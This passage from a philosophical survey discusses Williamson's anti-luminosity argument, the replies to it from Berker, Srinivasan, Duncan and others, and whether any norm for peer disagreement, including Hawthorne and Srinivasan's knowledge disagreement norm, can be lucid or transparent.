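Berker suggests that if Ann has reflected as hard as she can on whether she is cold, she will believe that she is cold only if she feels cold. He calls this link *constitutive*, meaning that it comes from the nature of feelings and of beliefs about them, not from Ann's skill at detecting her own states. The link would rule out the nearby false belief that the first version of Williamson's argument needs. Berker doesn't claim to have proved that the link exists, but he objects that Williamson has to assume that it doesn't, when people who think feelings are luminous mostly think so because they accept a link like this.

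Berker finds a reason to believe in the link, apart from wanting luminosity, in an example of Ernest Sosa's. Demons give a man a coherent set of beliefs that have nothing to do with his experiences. He believes that he has a splitting headache when nothing hurts, and that there is a black lump of coal in front of him when his visual experience is of a snowball. Berker thinks that there could be no such man, because a being so badly mismatched would not count as having both beliefs and experiences. That is plausible for a wholesale mismatch but, as he admits, it is much weaker than the claim that a careful person can never be wrong about whether she feels cold. Williamson only needs her to be capable of a tiny error near the border between feeling cold and not feeling cold.

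Weatherson describes one way a mind could have a built-in link between feeling cold and believing that one does. The brain state that constitutes Mr Davis's feeling cold also constitutes a belief that he feels cold. When the feeling ends, the belief ends too, so no false belief remains. Mr Davis may also have a more reflective judgment that he feels cold, in a different part of his brain. Weatherson allows that Williamson's argument may well work against this judgment. That concession is awkward for anyone who wants luminous norms, since a person applying a rule would presumably consult the reflective judgment. Weatherson says that whether our minds are like Mr Davis's is an open empirical question. He concludes only that Williamson hasn't shown that we lack luminous states, and he accepts that we might lack them.

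One objection concerns Srinivasan's repair, which says that if Ann believes that she feels cold, she could easily have gone on believing it a moment too long. Berker applies a similar premise repeatedly and ends up with a possible person who feels as if she were at the centre of the sun but believes that she feels cold. Srinivasan accepts that such a person is possible. She might be the victim of long psychological priming, or hold a theory of mind that made her distrust introspection. But she would be nothing like Ann, so her mistakes would not threaten what Ann knows.

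Vanrie (2020), in *Some Problems with the Anti‐Luminosity‐Argument*, objects that the argument from outright belief wrongly treats similarity as transitive. The problem may arise at *k*, again the last moment at which Ann feels cold. Given her disposition at *k* + 1, there is a case close to *k* + 1 in which she believes falsely. But safety at *k* concerns cases close to *k*, and a case close to *k* + 1 need not be close to *k*. Since the two moments are a millisecond apart, the extra distance looks negligible, though Vanrie argues that some natural ways of closing this gap in the argument fail.

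### Freezons

The constitutive link does not stop the second version of the argument, because confidence-safety counts even near-belief in a falsehood against knowledge.

To show what is wrong with the requirement, Berker invents a unit, the freezon, that measures how cold someone feels. Ann is at 50 freezons at dawn and at −50 by noon, and her confidence that she feels cold falls in step from 1 to 0. If *c* is her confidence and *f* is her feeling in freezons, then *f* = 100*c* − 50. She believes that she feels cold when her confidence is above 0.8. Berker supposes that she also feels cold exactly when her confidence is above 0.8, which is when she is above 30 freezons.

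If dawn is at six and she warms at a steady rate, she reaches the border between feeling cold and not feeling cold at 7:12. A millisecond earlier she is at about 30.000005 freezons and her confidence is about 0.80000005, so she feels cold and believes it. At 7:12 she neither feels cold nor believes that she does. She never has a false belief about it that morning, and this is not luck. Yet confidence-safety implies that a millisecond before 7:12 she didn't know that she felt cold, because at 7:12, although she no longer feels cold, she is practically as confident that she does. Berker finds this absurd, since her beliefs seem "as reliable as they possibly could be".

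Berker grants that Ann would ideally be certain that she feels cold until the moment she stops, when her confidence would drop straight to zero. But if only an ideal thinker knows throughout that she feels cold, then knowledge requires perfect reliability, which he thinks leads to scepticism. So he supposes instead that Ann's confidence stays close to 1, falls very steeply around the border and then stays close to 0. However steep the fall is, as long as it is continuous there are two moments, perhaps a nanosecond apart, between which she stops feeling cold and her confidence hardly changes. By confidence-safety, she doesn't know at the first of these moments that she feels cold.

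He compares Ann to a light that turns red when a room gets warmer than a certain temperature. No physical light changes colour instantly, and we don't call a good one unreliable for that. The comparison is effective against anyone who says that Ann is a poor judge of her feelings, but less so against someone who says only that there is a very short period in which she doesn't know, just as there is a moment when the light is neither clearly red nor clearly not.

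### Half-full glasses and receding barns

Srinivasan first replies with the example of Henry, who watches empty glasses fill. His confidence that a glass is at least half full always equals the proportion of it that is full, and he believes that it is at least half full when his confidence is 50% or more. He therefore never has a false belief about this, and by Berker's standard he should be as reliable as possible. But he is 20% confident that a glass is at least half full when it is only a fifth full, and still only 80% confident when it is four-fifths full. Most people could judge this better at a glance. Ann has the same fault in the original freezon example, since at nine o'clock, when she is at 0 freezons and well past the border, she is still 50% confident that she feels cold.

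Henry shows that the straight-line profile is not the best possible one, but he shows nothing about the profile with rounded corners, which is the one Berker needs. Henrietta has a rounded profile. Her confidence that the draining glass is at least half empty stays near zero until just before the halfway mark, climbs steeply through 79% to her 80% threshold, and soon afterwards reaches 100%. Srinivasan holds that Henrietta still doesn't know at the mark, because she tends to act on the claim an instant too early.

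In *Losing confidence in luminosity*, Goldstein and Waxman define a person's confidence in a claim as the chance that she will rely on it in practical reasoning. If Henrietta had to make 100 independent decisions at 79% confidence, we would expect her to treat the glass as half empty in about 79 of them. This makes it harder to say that nobody could be more reliable. But Goldstein and Waxman think that most of the debate has misidentified why luminosity fails. They derive its failure from the assumption that knowledge requires high confidence, without using a safety principle. On their view, Henrietta might lack knowledge at the halfway mark just because 80% confidence is too low.

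The most important reply is about barns. Berker and Srinivasan disagree about whether someone like Henrietta knows, so her case can't settle whether confidence-safety is true. Mirra's case, however, is a variation on the kind of example that persuades people to accept a safety requirement. Her beliefs are reliably true, but she is 70% confident about the real barns and 69% confident about the fakes, so she doesn't seem to know.

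We might hesitate to call 70% confidence knowledge even if there were no fake row, but the example also works with higher numbers. Suppose her threshold is 99% and she is 98% confident that the fakes are real. It is still odd to say that she knows the first row is real when she is almost certain that the fakes are real too. Confidence-safety therefore has some support that doesn't depend on first rejecting luminosity.

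As Srinivasan points out, it doesn't require perfection either, since even Henry can know things under it. If "slightly lower" confidence means up to five points lower, his belief passes the test whenever the glass is at least 55% full.

A defender can still refuse to apply to feelings a requirement that is plausible for barns. Mirra's confidence is supposed to track something outside her. If feeling cold, after careful reflection, just *is* believing that one feels cold, the belief has nothing further to track, and examples about perception are irrelevant. Srinivasan allows this reply but thinks it has a drawback. On this constitutive account, knowing one's own feelings is "no cognitive achievement", because it follows from the concept of a feeling that one can know it. Luminosity survives, but the knowledge involved is exempt from what we require of knowledge everywhere else. She adds that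 philosophers often adopted constitutive accounts in order to secure luminosity, in which case the accounts are not independent evidence for it. This is fair, but it does not refute the accounts, and her own examples help only to the extent that introspection is like perception.

### "I feel thus"

Duncan's defence in *What It's Like To Have a Cognitive Home* concedes much more, granting that feeling cold is not luminous. Believing that one feels *cold* means applying a general description to a sensation, and people can misapply a description in borderline cases. But Ann can also attend to her sensation and think "I feel *thus*". On Duncan's account, the sensation is then part of the concept she is using, and the concept lasts only as long as the sensation does. Once the sensation has changed, she can't have that belief, so there is no nearby case in which she has it and it is false.

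In *Luminosity Guaranteed*, Barz uses the same kind of concept and also accepts confidence-safety. He says the concept contains the sensation it refers to, much as a quotation contains the word it refers to. A millisecond after the sensation has gone, Ann can't form the thought, so she can't have 79% confidence in it.

The obvious worry is that this defence preserves very little knowledge. Someone who puts a hand on top of his head and says "I am this tall" can't be wrong, but he hasn't learned his height. Barz considers this comparison and replies that having a sensation already involves some idea of what it is like, whereas one can point at a thing without knowing anything about what it is. Duncan similarly argues that "I feel thus", thought on a crisp October morning, rules out feeling hot. He also describes how this thought can lead to more useful knowledge. If Ann knows that she feels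 thus and recognises that feeling thus is feeling cold, she can infer that she feels cold.

The middle step is fallible, as Duncan says, and anyone following a norm would need it. A rule for disagreement has to use general words such as "confident" or "peer". Ann can apply the rule only by judging whether those words fit her own state, and these concepts protect her from error only before she makes that judgement.

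### Is the argument a sorites after all?

Wai-hung Wong accuses Williamson of offering "a sorites argument in disguise". Puczyłowski explains the charge in *A Remark on Luminosity* (2014). MAR follows from two claims. The first, which nobody disputes, is that whatever a person knows is true. The second is that if Ann feels cold at one moment, she feels cold a millisecond later. This is the same kind of premise as the claim that adding one hair to a bald man leaves him bald, which, applied repeatedly, implies that a man with a full head of hair is bald.

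However, a good claim can follow from a bad one, as "Paris is in France" follows from "Paris and Tokyo are in France". Wong would have to show that MAR has no better support, and Srinivasan replies that Wong leaves out the support Williamson actually gives it, which is safety. Wong notes that Williamson would probably reject the bad premise, because Williamson thinks vague words have sharp boundaries whose location we can't know.

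Puczyłowski adds the example of someone watching a tall candle burn down. Reasoning like Williamson's leads to a contradiction about whether she can always know that it is tall, and he blames the vagueness of "tall". If we ask instead whether the candle is more than half its original height, a watcher with an accurate instrument can know at one moment that it is, although a millisecond later it isn't. The counterpart of MAR is then false. He is right about that watcher, but the reason is her instrument, not the precise wording. Someone judging by eye would tend to believe for slightly too long that more than half was left, so the counterpart of MAR is plausible for her even though "half" is precise.

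Cohen raises two objections that are harder to dismiss. The first is that confidence-safety follows from belief-safety only if a slight change in confidence never makes the difference between believing and not believing, which is a sorites premise. Srinivasan agrees, and uses the barn case to defend confidence-safety directly. Cohen's second objection is that the reasoning is circular. Williamson lets judgments about knowledge guide judgments about similarity, so anyone who counts neighbouring moments as similar enough may already have accepted MAR. Srinivasan admits the circularity. She thinks it is vicious only if the defender of luminosity was willing all along to deny that two moments a millisecond apart are similar, and few people would start from that position.

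The argument does not need the long chain of steps that makes it look like a sorites. Barz restates it without MAR for two moments, the last at which the person feels cold and the next one. The person could easily have believed at the second moment that he felt cold, so his belief at the first is not safe. This version assumes that there is a last moment of feeling cold. In a review of a book by Kit Fine, Williamson describes a logic of vagueness that allows one to deny that every case in such a series either is or is not a case of the condition. Fine applies it to both the sorites and the anti-luminosity argument. A defender of luminosity who adopted this logic could refuse to accept that there is a last moment, but that would not help with a condition that has a stipulated sharp border, such as experiencing at least 100 units of cold.

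### Belief, judgment and deliberation

Rules for disagreement concern beliefs, not feeling cold, so it matters whether the anti-luminosity argument also works for beliefs. Puczyłowski tests it on a simplified notion of belief, on which a person believes whatever she considers more likely than not. Suppose Ann's confidence that the share is 43 slowly falls below 50%. If she knows at one moment that she believes the share is 43, must she still believe it a millisecond later? He has no conclusive argument either way.

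Part of the difficulty is that Srinivasan's premise about dispositions has to support a different claim here. In the case of cold, Ann's belief outlasts a sensation, whereas here her belief *that she believes* would have to outlast the belief itself. That could happen, since people sometimes think they hold opinions that they have lost without noticing, but the story about the cold morning doesn't show that it could easily happen to Ann within a millisecond.

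Jenkins (2018), in *Luminosity in the stream of consciousness*, accepts that the anti-luminosity argument works against mental states but argues that it overlooks mental events and processes. He understands judging as a conscious act of accepting a claim. But a person can also accept a claim merely for the sake of argument. He suggests that an acceptance is a judgment because the person takes herself to be judging, and in that case she plausibly knows that she is.

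Jenkins treats deliberation in much the same way. Someone working out the quickest way home judges that the train takes 30 minutes and then that the bus takes an hour. If she has lost track of what she was trying to work out by the time she makes the second judgment, that judgment is no longer part of deliberating about the way home. Williamson's argument needs a gradual change, and Jenkins thinks there is none here. The end of a judgment noticeably changes one's conscious life, as the end of a flash of light does. Nobody thinks that I must still be seeing a flash a millisecond from now in order to know that I am seeing it now.

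The argument might also be run on a different series, in which someone keeps judging that a claim is true and gradually slides into merely saying it to herself. At some point, it seems, she would think that she was judging and be wrong. Jenkins answers that if things are for her just as they are when she judges, and she takes herself to be judging, there is no ground for denying that she is, even if no belief results. He borrows an example from Christopher Peacocke, in which a woman judges that foreign degrees are as good as those from her own country, but her hiring decisions show that she doesn't believe it.

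This is more convincing about judging than about deliberating. A reviewer of Jenkins's article remarked that people do say they stared at a map for five minutes before remembering that they were trying to find the way home. Planning a journey can also fade into daydreaming about it without any noticeable change. *Comment on Action and Luminosity* (Blog of the APA, 2018) discusses an argument that relies on such gradations between doing something and not doing it. The commentator agrees with the argument's conclusion but has doubts about the reasoning.

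Even if Jenkins is right about both, Peacocke's example limits how much Ann gains. She can know that she is judging the share to be 43, but it doesn't follow that she knows she believes it, let alone that she knows she is judging well.

### What luminous feelings would do for Ann and Beth

Suppose that the defenders are right and that Ann's feelings and beliefs are all luminous, including how confident she is. She then meets one requirement of the equal weight view, but she still has to tell whether Beth is a peer. That is a condition in the external world, and Berker agrees with Williamson that the argument works for such conditions, such as the temperature outdoors being below a certain figure. Because a person's sense of temperature is inexact, someone who stopped believing that it was below the figure at exactly the right instant would have done so by luck, and in some very similar situation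 would have gone on believing it.

Suppose Beth's arithmetic gets worse over many years, until she gets 60 bills in 100 right, down from 95, while Ann's stays the same. At one dinner Beth is only just good enough to count as Ann's peer, and by the next she isn't. One more evening hardly changes Beth's record, so Ann could easily still believe at the next dinner that Beth is her peer. Ann's belief is therefore not safe at the last dinner where Beth is a peer. No constitutive link between Beth's being a peer and Ann's believing it can make the belief safe, because Beth's skill at division, like the temperature outdoors, doesn't depend on what Ann thinks of it.

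Ann's reliability is a fact about her, but believing she is reliable doesn't make her so. Over a long evening she might slowly become too tired to add well without noticing, since tiredness can also affect how well people judge their own tiredness.

Whether she has *reasoned* well is the most contested case, because an internalist may claim a constitutive link here too. Berker formulates one that he says people with internalist leanings find extremely plausible: if someone has done everything she can to decide whether a belief is rational, she believes that it is rational only if it is. This may be true in a sense of "rational" on which Ann is rational to believe 43, having checked her sum as carefully as one can at a dinner table. But in that sense a belief can be rational when the arithmetic behind it is wrong, and Beth's answer gives Ann reason to doubt the arithmetic. Aisha, the pilot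 short of oxygen, calculated her fuel correctly, but no amount of careful reflection at that altitude puts her in a position to know that she did.

Berker makes a more modest suggestion for those who accept Williamson's argument. Justified belief doesn't have to be safe, because people can justifiably believe falsehoods. He might justifiably believe that his copy of *Knowledge and Its Limits* is on his desk when a burglar has already taken it. So whenever Ann feels cold, she may at least be in a position to believe it *justifiably*, even in the minutes when she can't know it. Berker calls conditions of this sort *lustrous*. Feelings may well be lustrous, but peerhood isn't. Srinivasan's thesis says that our knowledge of whether we are violating norms is "hostage to forces outside our control", and the same is true of our justification for beliefs about other people's abilities. If a friend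 whom Ann has every reason to trust falsely tells her that Beth has been getting her sums wrong for months, Beth is still her peer, but Ann is no longer justified in believing that she is.

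## Why no disagreement norm is transparent

When Beth is Ann's peer but Ann can't know it, a rule about peers applies to Ann without her being able to tell. In "Disagreement Without Transparency" (2013), John Hawthorne and Amia Srinivasan argue that switching to a rule about something else won't help, because any rule has to mention some condition, and no condition is transparent. Srinivasan's 2015 paper draws on their chapter and applies the argument to rules for action as well as belief.

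### From conditions to norms

On her account, a norm has the form "you ought to do this if and only if C", where C is the triggering condition. When C doesn't hold, you ought not to do it. A simple conciliatory norm of this form is that Ann ought to average her credence with Beth's if and only if Beth is her peer. Ann knows this norm. Could it be lucid?

1. If the norm is lucid, Ann is always in a position to know whether averaging would conform to it.
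2. Averaging conforms to it exactly when Beth is Ann's peer.
3. So if the norm is lucid, Ann is always in a position to work out whether Beth is her peer.
4. But no condition is transparent, so Ann is not always in a position to know whether Beth is her peer.
5. So the norm is not lucid.

The argument still holds if we replace Beth's being a peer with any other triggering condition and averaging with any other response, so its conclusion also covers norms that nobody has thought of yet.

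Srinivasan denies only that people can tell what a norm requires on every occasion. She allows that a norm can be *contextually* lucid, meaning that people can tell what it requires on some occasions, perhaps most. Olson (2015), in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, a review of the volume that contains the chapter, summarises it as claiming that we can judge neither that other people know something nor that we do, which is stronger than the argument needs.

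If a norm merely permits something, a person can be sure of conforming to it by not doing that thing. In Srinivasan's example, Arthur may eat a cake if and only if someone baked it for him. Even if he has no idea who the cake is for, he can be sure of conforming by leaving it alone. Similarly, if Ann may keep a disputed belief only when some condition obtains, she can be sure of conforming by giving up every belief that anyone disputes. Srinivasan doubts that this really makes such norms transparent, because people always find themselves already believing things. Ann would also have to give up most of her opinions.

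### A peer within three points

Line 4 can be true of an ordinary dispute. Suppose a peer is anyone whose reliability is within 3 percentage points of one's own. Ann gets 90% of bills right and Beth gets 87%, a gap of exactly 3 points, so Beth is a peer. If Ann's credence that the share is 43 dollars is 0.8 and Beth's is 0.2, Ann ought to move to 0.5. If Beth got only 86% right, she would not be a peer, and Ann could stay at 0.8.

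Ann has never seen these percentages. Suppose the two friends have a record of 100 bills for which they later learned the right answer. If their mistakes are independent, the usual 95% margin of error on the gap between their scores is about 9 points either way. If Ann is in fact 3 points more accurate, the record could easily show Beth 5 points ahead or 11 points behind. They would need about 7,800 bills, or 150 years of weekly dinners, to tell a gap of 3 points from a gap of 4 with the same confidence.

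Better information narrows the range in which Ann can't tell whether Beth is a peer, but doesn't eliminate it. If she could judge the gap, measured in whole points, to within 1 point, she could know that Beth is a peer when the gap is 2 or less, and that Beth isn't one when it is 5 or more. At 3 or 4 she could know neither. If she can judge the gap only to within 4 points, she can never know that anyone is her peer, because even a friend who is exactly as good as she is might, for all she knows, be 4 points worse.

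The sharp cut-off makes matters worse than they need to be. It is strange that a single point of Beth's reliability should decide whether Ann ends up at 0.5 or 0.8. A conciliationist could instead ask Ann to weigh the two answers by how likely each of them is to be right. If exactly one of them is right and their mistakes are independent, the chance that it is Ann is

(0.90 × 0.13) / (0.90 × 0.13 + 0.10 × 0.87),

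which is about 57%. If Beth's reliability were 86%, it would be about 59%. A one-point mistake about Beth would then lead Ann astray by only two points of confidence. This is a large practical improvement, but the norm still isn't lucid, since Ann can't tell whether it requires 57% or 59%.

Another option is a norm about people who *appear* to be peers. Gerken, in *Disagreement and Epistemic Injustice from a Communal Perspective*, counts people as peers if they have roughly the same evidence, are about equally competent and have considered the question with about equal care. He points out that someone in a dispute often can't easily tell whether the other person meets these conditions. In an anonymous online forum, an apparent peer may be "an overconfident ignoramus". Gerken still thinks that an apparent peer's disagreement should cause some self-doubt, unless it is irrational to take the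 person for a peer.

Ann would find this norm easier to use because she wouldn't have to know Beth's true reliability. But appearances can also change gradually. If Beth makes one small slip after another, she may at some point only just seem to be Ann's peer, and Ann may then be unable to tell whether Beth still seems to be one. Anyone who accepts Williamson's argument about feeling cold has the same reason to deny that appearances are transparent.

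### Evidence and justification

The right-reasons norm permits someone to keep a belief if the shared evidence supports it. We can apply the argument to Christensen's two weather forecasters by supposing that their data change in tiny steps, so that the probability of rain given the data falls from 55% to 45%. Near 50%, a forecaster who still thinks the data favour rain could easily have thought so when the data no longer favoured it.

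An argument that relies on gradual change doesn't apply to the dinner bill, because it is a necessary truth that a fifth of 225 is 45, and this can't gradually stop being true during the evening. Srinivasan has another reason for thinking that we aren't always in a position to know such truths. Someone with strong evidence that she has taken a drug that prevents people from doing simple sums may not be in a position to know even that 2 plus 2 isn't 5. Beth, who added correctly, is in a milder version of this situation, because Ann's answer is some evidence that Beth has made a mistake. Conciliationists and their opponents disagree partly about whether this evidence is enough to stop Beth from knowing that the share is 45.

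Thomas Kelly now defends a "Total Evidence View", on which the right response depends on all of a person's evidence, including the disagreement itself. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, he too doubts that there are easy norms for hard cases. Kelly thinks that to tell whether Beth is being dogmatic in dismissing Ann, we have to judge how well supported Beth's belief was in the first place. Hypocrisy is different, because we can identify it by comparing what someone does with what he preaches, without knowing which moral standards are correct. Kelly's conclusion about dogmatism doesn't depend on Williamson's argument, so someone who thinks feelings are luminous might still accept it.

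The argument about the peer norm also applies to Lackey's justificationist view, because growing tired over a long evening can lower Ann's justification below the level at which she may stand firm.

### Replacing knowledge with probability

Olson suggests that readers who reject knowledge-first epistemology may not share the chapter's bleak conclusion. Srinivasan replies that she talks about knowledge only for simplicity. She could make the same point with justified belief, because people can have justified but false beliefs about whether a norm's condition is met.

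A more ambitious response is to drop knowledge altogether and write the rules in terms of probability. Williamson considers this in *Why epistemology cannot be operationalized* (2008). "Operational epistemology" is his name for the attempt to find rules for thinking that always let us tell, at least in principle, whether we are following them. He had argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* that only trivial rules meet this standard, and the later paper extends the argument to probabilistic settings, partly by considering how probable it is, on someone's evidence, that a claim has a certain probability on that same evidence.

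A small example shows how such probabilities can cause problems for a rule. Suppose Ann knows that her own reliability is 90%, but her evidence about Beth's reliability only narrows it to within 2 points of the true figure, with each whole number in that range equally likely. Ann's rule is to treat Beth as a peer if and only if her evidence makes it at least 80% probable that Beth is one.

If Beth's true figure is 88, Ann's evidence leaves open 86, 87, 88, 89 and 90. Beth is a peer at four of these five figures, so the probability that she is a peer is 80% and the rule applies. But for all Ann knows, the true figure is 86 or 87. The probability would then be only 40% or 60% respectively, and the rule would not apply.

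| Beth's true reliability | Probability that she is a peer | Does the rule apply? | Probability that the rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 40% | No | 20% |
| 87% | 60% | No | 40% |
| 88% | 80% | Yes | 60% |
| 89% | 100% | Yes | 80% |
| 90% | 100% | Yes | 100% |

Ann could adopt a further rule of using the first one only when it is at least 80% likely to apply. At 89% this further rule applies, but on her evidence the probability that it does is only 60%. Adding more rules changes the cases where this problem arises but doesn't remove it.

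The example assumes Ann can't tell that her evidence leaves open exactly the numbers from 86 to 90. If she could, she could infer that Beth's true figure is 88, the number in the middle. The assumption makes sense if her evidence is what she knows, since people don't always know what they know, but an internalist who thinks that our evidence is always open to reflection will reject it. So examples of this kind don't refute access internalism on their own, but they do show that we can't make a rule lucid just by writing it in terms of probability.

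### The knowledge disagreement norm

If no norm is transparent, then people's inability to always tell who has knowledge is no special objection to a norm that depends on knowledge, such as Hawthorne and Srinivasan's knowledge disagreement norm. This norm requires Ann to trust Beth if and only if doing so would give Ann knowledge, to dismiss Beth if and only if keeping her own belief would give Ann knowledge, and otherwise to suspend judgment. Since nobody can know something false, the norm doesn't normally require Ann both to trust Beth and to dismiss her. Broncano-Berrocal and Simion report that the norm is based on a ranking of outcomes in which knowledge is best, suspending judgment is second and belief without knowledge is worst. Hawthorne and Srinivasan find this ranking natural for anyone who thinks that knowledge is the main goal of our thinking.

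The norm is attractive partly because it doesn't mention peers. It covers a dispute between a doctor and a patient as well as one between Ann and Beth, and nobody has to decide how many points apart two peers can be. It also requires no separate theory of disagreement, since it looks like a special case of the rule that people should believe only what they know.

Some of the norm's results are odd, though. If three accountants at the next table tell Beth that the share is 43, but she still knows that it is 45, the norm requires her to dismiss them all. Hawthorne and Srinivasan seem willing to accept results like this. Christensen and Lackey (2013) report in *Introduction* that the two raise difficulties for the view that someone who knows something should stop believing it when apparent superiors disagree.

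It therefore matters whether knowledge can survive such opposition. If disagreement usually destroyed knowledge, the norm would require people to suspend judgment in most disputes. Broncano-Berrocal and Simion say that Hawthorne and Srinivasan, like many knowledge-first philosophers, deny that contrary evidence destroys knowledge in this way. On this view, Beth seems to break a norm only because she is to blame for ignoring the accountants. Broncano-Berrocal and Simion doubt this explanation but accept it for the sake of argument.

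Their own objections are to the ranking and to the norm's usefulness. One person might have a true belief with a good deal of justification, but not quite enough for knowledge, while another disagrees on the basis of an unjustified false belief. The norm requires the first to give up her true belief and the second to suspend judgment, even though he could have exchanged his false belief for a true one with some justification. Broncano-Berrocal and Simion think that if knowledge is gold, true belief should at least be silver. Hawthorne and Srinivasan could answer that a true belief that falls short of knowledge may be true only by luck. That is plausible for a guess, but much less so for a belief that just misses the standard.

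The objection about usefulness is that the norm's content is too close to its goal. Someone who wants to become a biologist can use the advice to study hard and go to biology school, but not the advice to become a biologist. Broncano-Berrocal and Simion agree that demanding a lucid norm is unreasonable, but they think it is fair to ask for an informative one. Their alternative takes no stand on whether knowledge is the goal, whereas Faria proposes a different knowledge-based norm.

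A further difficulty resembles some cases that philosophers use against objective norms in ethics. Suppose a waiter tells Ann and Beth that one of them has been working from the correct bill and the other from a misprint, but not which is which. Suppose also that whoever has the correct bill knows the share, and that the other could come to know it by trusting her. Ann can then work out that suspending judgment would violate the norm, because one of her other options, keeping her belief or trusting Beth, would leave her with knowledge. Yet it seems sensible to suspend judgment, at least until someone checks the bills.

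In a footnote, Srinivasan discusses the ethical cases, in which an agent blamelessly does something she knows is not the best option because each option that might be best is too risky. Srinivasan isn't sure what to say about these cases.

Hawthorne and Srinivasan don't claim that their norm is fully satisfying. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they think epistemologists want a principled, general and intuitively satisfying answer, and that such an answer would have to tie what people ought to believe to transparent conditions. Bogardus and Brinkerhoff (2015), also reviewing the volume in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, connect this to praise and blame. We want a norm that people violate when they deserve blame and follow when they deserve credit. But if people can be justifiably mistaken about whether a norm's condition obtains, some will violate it through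 no fault of their own. Replacing the knowledge norm with a more internal one doesn't remove this mismatch between violating a norm and deserving blame, which is why the chapter describes "a general problem for the ambition to formulate all sorts of epistemic norms".

### Setting the table and buying a Ferrari

One reason for wanting a lucid norm is that norms are supposed to guide people. (Srinivasan quotes Jim Pryor's statement of this demand, though Pryor himself doesn't endorse it.) Srinivasan thinks that norms in the everyday sense can guide us without being lucid. One of her examples concerns the Seder, the ritual meal at Passover, where one ought to set one more place than there will be guests. Sometimes a guest fails to turn up or a stranger appears at the door, so the host can't always know how many places to set. But it would be odd to say that nobody can follow this norm, since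 hosts often know who is coming.

Perhaps, then, a norm can guide us as long as we can *sometimes* tell what it requires. Externalist norms easily meet this standard. Suppose Jen's flatmate says that Sarah is enjoying her pasta. Jen can tell that she knows Sarah isn't in the room, so she can tell that the knowledge disagreement norm requires her to dismiss him.

An internalist could still ask that people be able to tell what a norm requires when they need it. People need a norm for disagreement mainly when it isn't obvious who is right, which is when the knowledge norm is hardest to apply. This is a much better objection than simply that the norm isn't transparent, and it also applies to the right-reasons norm.

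Srinivasan's other example suggests that even this may be too demanding. Its norm is that everyone with a ticket in a fair lottery ought to buy a Ferrari today if and only if the ticket will win tomorrow. Plausibly, no ticket-holder can know today what this norm requires of her. But she can know that her ticket will probably lose, and so that she will probably conform if she doesn't buy the car. Srinivasan thinks the norm still guides her. She proposes that a norm guides us on an occasion only if it has some non-arbitrary connection to a norm that is lucid on that occasion. In the lottery, the lucid norm could be not to buy a Ferrari if one's ticket will probably lose. She leaves open which connections count.

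Ann is often in the ticket-holder's position. She can't tell whether Beth is within 3 points of her, but she may know that Beth probably is. She may also know that neither keeping her belief nor trusting Beth is likely to give her knowledge. In that case, suspending judgment will probably conform to the knowledge norm.

But "do whatever will probably conform" isn't always good advice. After the waiter's announcement, Ann has an even chance of conforming if she keeps her belief, an even chance if she trusts Beth, and no chance if she suspends judgment. If she followed the advice, she would pick one of the two answers arbitrarily. She would do better to use the ranking behind the norm. If belief without knowledge is bad enough, a 50% risk of it outweighs a 50% chance of knowledge, and she should suspend judgment until she has seen both bills. So the norm may guide her best when she considers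 how good or bad the outcomes are as well as her chances of conforming.

Ethicists sometimes separate the standard that makes an action right from the procedure people should use to decide what to do. A defender of the knowledge norm could similarly treat it as the standard and give Ann a simpler procedure, such as redoing the sum whenever Beth disagrees. Srinivasan points out that the procedure won't be lucid either. The two then differ only in degree, unless nobody can ever tell what the standard requires.

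### Breaking a norm blamelessly

Besides guidance, some philosophers want a norm that no competent person who knows it can blamelessly break. Srinivasan calls this the Alignment View and argues that no norm satisfies it.

Srinivasan's main example is Fred, who is choosing between two charities and knows that he ought to give to the more effective one. He researches them thoroughly and gives to Charity B because his evidence suggests that it is more effective, but in fact Charity A is. Fred has violated the norm, though he doesn't seem to be to blame. He controls whether he gives to B, but not whether giving to B violates the norm. Srinivasan calls this "bad performance luck". It differs from the bad luck in results that philosophers often discuss, as when a man gives his sick dog a medicine that he has good reason to trust and it kills her, because giving to B is a violation whatever happens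 afterwards. Srinivasan holds that every norm that isn't lucid leaves room for bad performance luck.

The same thing can happen to Ann. Suppose that Beth is 3 points less reliable than Ann, but their record of 100 bills happens to put Beth 10 points behind. Ann consults the record, concludes that Beth isn't a peer and keeps her belief. She has violated the three-point norm, even though she took more care than most people would.

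A person can also conform to a norm by luck and still deserve criticism. Beth does this with the knowledge norm if she knows that the share is 45 but dismisses Ann out of vanity. Srinivasan notes that lucidity wouldn't prevent this, because even if Fred could always know which charity was better, he might give to the right one for a bad reason.

A norm could refer to blame explicitly, by requiring people to revise a belief if and only if they would be blameworthy for not revising it. Anyone who violated this norm would be to blame. Srinivasan replies that they would be to blame for violating some other norm, to which this one tacitly refers, and that the other norm isn't lucid.

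Jonathan Kvanvig denies that reasoning can be blameless but irrational. As Bogardus and Brinkerhoff describe his view, a fallacious inference that someone makes because she has been drugged is rational if it is *fully* excusable. They find this hard to accept. The view rules out blameless irrationality only by counting some plainly bad reasoning as rational.

In *The Fragile Estate*, Srinivasan suggests that a theorist who can't accept this kind of luck should hold that what we ought to do depends on our beliefs about what we ought to do. She doubts that even this makes the relevant conditions transparent. On a crude version of the view, Ann would be right to keep 43 simply because she thought she ought to. Srinivasan would rather accept the luck. Sometimes, she writes, what matters most is "not whether we have done our best, but whether we have done well".

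### When the complaint rebounds

Internalists often object that people can't always follow a norm about reliability or knowledge, or that they can break it blamelessly. If no condition is transparent, both objections also apply to whatever norm the internalist prefers. Suppose that norm tells Ann to believe what is probable on her evidence. She can't always tell what that is, and when she blamelessly gets it wrong, she blamelessly violates the norm. Srinivasan concludes that these objections can't be a decisive reason to prefer internalist norms.

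Bogardus and Brinkerhoff worry that the chapter's argument is either self-defeating or harmless. It seems self-defeating if it implies that we should accept no norms, since that is itself a norm, and harmless if it raises a problem for everyone, "and so no one in particular". The charge of self-defeat seems mistaken, because the argument implies that there are no norms only if we add that every genuine norm must be lucid, and people who reject that demand can keep their norms. The second worry is close to Srinivasan's point about complaints that also apply to the people who make them. But a problem that everyone shares still matters to anyone who has used it to argue against someone else.

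They also take up Hawthorne and Srinivasan's observation that what someone "must" do depends on which facts we consider, and suggest that it may explain away part of the debate. Beth ought to keep her answer given the arithmetic, but perhaps she ought to move towards Ann's given only what she can reasonably believe about herself and Ann. Conciliationists and their opponents might then both be right, because they are answering different questions. This might settle some disputes, but it wouldn't produce a transparent norm. If no conditions are transparent, Beth can't always know what she can reasonably believe or whether she added correctly.

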